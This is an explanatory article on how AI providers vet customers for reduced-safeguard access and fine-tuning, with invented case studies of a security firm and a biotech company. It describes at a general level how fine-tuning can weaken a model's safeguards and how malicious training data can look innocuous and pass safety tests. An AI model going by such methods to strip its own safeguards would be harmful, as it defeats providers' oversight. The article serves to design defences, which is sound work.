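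A refused applicant should learn which item they failed and what evidence might change the answer, but the provider can keep its fraud-detection methods secret. Appeals should go to someone who took no part in the first decision and can accept unusual evidence, and that person should answer within ten working days. The reviewer should also write down a reason, because if several decisions are overturned on the same ground, the original approver may be applying a bad rule.

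### Why fine-tuning needs its own decision

Researchers at Stanford's AI institute, HAI, have found that further training can weaken a model's safeguards. The provider's earlier safety tests are therefore weak evidence that the tuned model is safe. Toh and Jain make this argument mainly about models that anyone can download. The risk is smaller when the provider keeps the tuned model on its own computers, but the provider still has to test again.

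Fine-tuning also changes what the provider has to watch. Through monitoring, the provider can catch an API customer's dangerous requests one at a time, but a tuned model may behave differently for everyone who uses it, including people who joined the customer after the fine-tuning.

Checking the training data and the finished model cannot replace vetting the customer. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns that a malicious customer's dataset can look innocuous and that the resulting model can appear harmless in tests. The paper proposes having an AI agent investigate each training job, which could help, but the provider would still want to know who the customer is and why they want the model.

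A customer with permission to use an exploit-writing model would therefore need a new decision before training one. Permission to train should cover one dataset and one starting model, because OpenAI and Microsoft both let customers train an already tuned model further.

### What providers allow now

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. It stopped accepting new organisations on 7 May 2026, and on 2 July it shut out those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers cannot start training jobs from 6 January 2027. Tuned models keep working until OpenAI retires the base model, which for GPT-4.1 will be on 14 January. A customer who tunes GPT-4.1 just before the January deadline will therefore be able to use the tuned model for little more than a week, unless OpenAI agrees to provide dedicated capacity.

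Microsoft offers fine-tuning on more models. *Customize a model with fine-tuning* lists several from OpenAI, including GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, and a few open-weight models such as Llama 3.3. In February 2026 Microsoft also extended training on GPT-4o for existing customers. It is stricter about GPT-5. Customers must request approval before tuning it by reinforcement, a method that trains a model by scoring its answers, and the announcement does not give the approval criteria (Microsoft, 2026). VentureBeat reported that OpenAI similarly limited reinforcement fine-tuning to verified organisations when it launched the method on o4-mini in 2025.

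Google made fine-tuning generally available for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November. Its tuning announcements in October and November were for Gemini 3 models, although it was already selling Gemini 4. Tessl (2026), a software company's blog, reports that enterprise customers can still fine-tune Claude through Amazon Bedrock.

These companies mostly restrict fine-tuning by choosing which models to offer and, at OpenAI and for GPT-4o at Microsoft, by favouring existing customers. Withholding the strongest models reduces the danger no matter who applies. Favouring existing customers makes sense when a service is closing, but it is a poor substitute for vetting. A company that tuned a model for customer emails last year may want something different now, and under OpenAI's timeline it does not have to explain the change.

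### How they check the data and the model

OpenAI rejects training files that contain too many examples that break its policies. It then tests the tuned model in 13 categories and blocks it if too many answers in any category fail, according to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*. The categories include hate, violence, self-harm, sexual content and advice on breaking the law.

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, in a version written for GPT-4o, describes two similar stages. Microsoft screens the data before training, then holds simulated conversations with the finished model, checking both times for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. Customers cannot change the limits, and Microsoft keeps only the verdict on whether the customer may deploy the model.

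To fine-tune a Gemini model, a Google customer chooses the model, uploads a dataset and starts the job. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes an optional evaluation, and the example it gives measures fluency rather than safety. Google may run other checks that its instructions do not mention.

Neither OpenAI's nor Microsoft's list has a category for biology or hacking, though OpenAI's category for illegal acts might catch some requests. A model fine-tuned on laboratory data could pass every test on hate and self-harm and still be more likely than before to help with a dangerous experiment. A customer with a full file therefore needs tests in its own field, though general tests are reasonable for a model that writes marketing emails.

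Automated checks can also stop harmless work. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer reported that OpenAI had rejected a training file as unsafe, even though OpenAI's own moderation tool had found nothing wrong with it and the same data had worked with an older model. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another customer reran a job that had passed before, using the same data and settings, and the model failed. According to a reply, OpenAI had released an update to prevent this. Two posts don't establish how often such errors occur, but they are a good reason to let a person rerun the test on appeal.

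### Extra checks for a fine-tuning file

The applicant should describe where the training data came from, what it contains and why the model needs it. Software can screen all the data, and a specialist can read a random sample and compare it with the description. The provider then stores a digital fingerprint of the approved data, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file, so the customer can't swap in different data before training starts.

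Before releasing the tuned model, the provider should run the same dangerous requests through the original and tuned versions. The approver sets the pass mark before seeing the results. The provider should keep the scores as well as the verdict, because a customer whose models pass more narrowly each time deserves closer review.

The file should name the people who may use the tuned model. Microsoft separates the right to train a model from the right to deploy it, but the customer assigns both. For a full file, the provider itself should control the release. It should also block copying, because Microsoft's service lets customers copy saved versions of a tuned model to other subscriptions.

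Deletion should cover the tuned model, every saved version from training and the uploaded data. Switching the model off does not delete it. Microsoft, for example, removes a tuned model from service after 15 days without use, but the customer can put it back into service at any time.

### A six-person security testing firm

Both applicants below are invented. The first is a security testing firm that two friends started 14 months ago. It wants a model that will write exploits for its penetration tests, so its application needs a full file.

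| Item | What the reviewer found | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and ownership | The public registry and photo IDs match; the founders each own half | Nothing |
| Record and integrity | A good reference from one founder's former employer; the firm disclosed that another provider had refused it for lack of credentials | A reference for the other founder |
| Stated purpose | A hospital group confirmed by phone that it had hired the firm four months ago | Proof of permission for future tests |
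| Need for this level | The ordinary model had refused 40 requests in two months, 31 of them for exploits in commissioned tests | A reason to give access to all six staff, since only three are testers |
| Customer's security | Everyone signs in with a hardware key | Company laptops for two of the testers |
| Provider's capacity to monitor | Staff can examine an alert within an hour on weekdays | Weekend cover |
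| Conflicts of interest | The first reviewer used to work with one of the founders | A reviewer with no tie to the firm |
| Conditions | The firm will let the provider store its prompts for 30 days | A way to confirm each new job |
| Expiry | The firm asked for 12 months | Any record of using this kind of access |

The provider passes the file to a second reviewer, who asks the firm for permission to contact another provider that had refused the firm access. That provider confirms that the problem was missing credentials, not misuse. The second founder's former employer also sends a reference.

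The approver gives the three testers access for six months. A firm this young has little history, so much of the case rests on the hospital's confirmation and the two references. The approver writes that the main worry is an attack on a system whose owner never agreed to it, and sets these conditions:

- the two testers get company laptops before their access starts;
- the firm registers each job in advance, with the client's name, the network addresses and the dates;
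- the client confirms the job directly to the provider, or places a code on the server to show that it controls it;
- the firm gives two days' notice of weekend tests, so that the provider can arrange cover;
- the provider phones the client about one job in five, chosen at random.

Registering jobs will slow the firm down, and some clients won't want an AI company to know that they are testing their defences. The code on the server is partly for these clients, since they can place it there without explaining what the test is for. The firm could still do the most sensitive jobs with the ordinary model.

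The firm must also list its accounts on cloud platforms, because a suspension has little effect if the same tester can continue through another account. Google Cloud, for example, began offering Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program in preview in September 2026.

In the fourth month, a tester asks the model to attack an address that is not on the register. Within the hour, the provider suspends the firm's access to the model with reduced safeguards but leaves its ordinary account open. The firm explains that its client, a parcel company, moved its payroll server to a new host over the weekend. The reviewer phones the parcel company, which confirms the move, and the provider restores the suspended access the next morning.

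The firm has lost a day's work over an honest mistake. The reviewer records the incident and adds a rule that the client must confirm any change of address before the test continues. A second unregistered address would bring the renewal decision forward, because the firm would then know the rule.

### A biotechnology company with an undisclosed investor

The second applicant has 45 employees and designs virus shells that carry gene therapies into patients' cells. It wants to fine-tune a capable model on 60,000 laboratory measurements so that the model can suggest which designs to test next. Similar knowledge might help someone alter a dangerous virus, so its application needs a full file and a second approver.

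The applicant's identity is easy to confirm, but its ownership is not. The founders hold 62% of the shares and a holding company holds the other 38%. The applicant says a confidentiality agreement prevents it from naming the investor behind the holding company. A check limited to majority owners in excluded countries would not flag this. But the investment agreement entitles the investor to copies of all research results, so an unknown person could receive anything the applicant discovers with the model's help.

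Without the investor's name, the compliance officer also can't finish the conflicts check, because the investor might own part of the AI provider or of a rival that the provider supplies.

Most of the other evidence is favorable. Two former colleagues of the scientific director, whom the reviewer found independently, speak well of her, and a university hospital confirms the project. One of the provider's two biologists has time for another customer. But a contractor can open the drive that holds the training data, and the company has not tried anything less powerful than fine-tuning a capable model.

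The approvers refuse the application for now and leave the company's ordinary account open. They write that they cannot tell who would receive the results and the company has not shown it needs this level of access. They set no conditions or expiry date, because no condition would make up for not knowing who the investor is.

The company appeals, pointing out that its agreement allows disclosure to professional advisers who promise secrecy. The appeal reviewer accepts this route, and an outside lawyer tells two people at the provider that the investor is a retired drug executive's family firm with no ties to the provider or its rivals. The company also locks the drive and runs the missing comparison. Its scientists pick a successful design 20 times in 100, compared with 12 for the ordinary model with the measurements in its prompts and 19 for a small tuned model, so neither model would help.

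The approvers now allow the training, with conditions. Eight named scientists may use the model for six months. The investor may read the company's reports but not use the model, and nobody may copy it to another account. Within 30 days of expiry, the provider will delete the model, its saved versions and the training data.

The biologist reads a sample of 600 measurements and finds 15 from a project that the application did not mention. The company explains the project and removes all the data from it. The provider then stores a fingerprint of the remaining data and begins training.

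For the final test, the outside specialist writes 200 dangerous requests. The original model refuses 194 of them. The approvers have already decided that the tuned model must refuse at least 190, which allows for a few differences due to chance. It refuses 181, so the provider withholds it. The provider then trains a second version with safety examples mixed into the data, an existing defence that *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* mentions. This version refuses 192, and the provider releases it. Monitoring continues, because a model that passes a test can still misbehave in situations the test did not cover.

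Four months later, the family firm sells its 38% to a company registered the week before. The biotechnology company reports the sale, as its conditions require, but says it doesn't know who the new owners are. The provider stops all further training that day and gives the biotechnology company 14 days to name them. The eight scientists can keep using the model in the meantime, because nothing in their requests looks unusual and the hospital's project depends on their work. If the biotechnology company doesn't name the owners by the deadline, the provider will delete the model.

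The company promises not to send the new shareholder any reports until then, but the provider can't check this. If the tests had shown the model was much better than the original at anything dangerous, the provider should have suspended it immediately, however much that disrupted the project.
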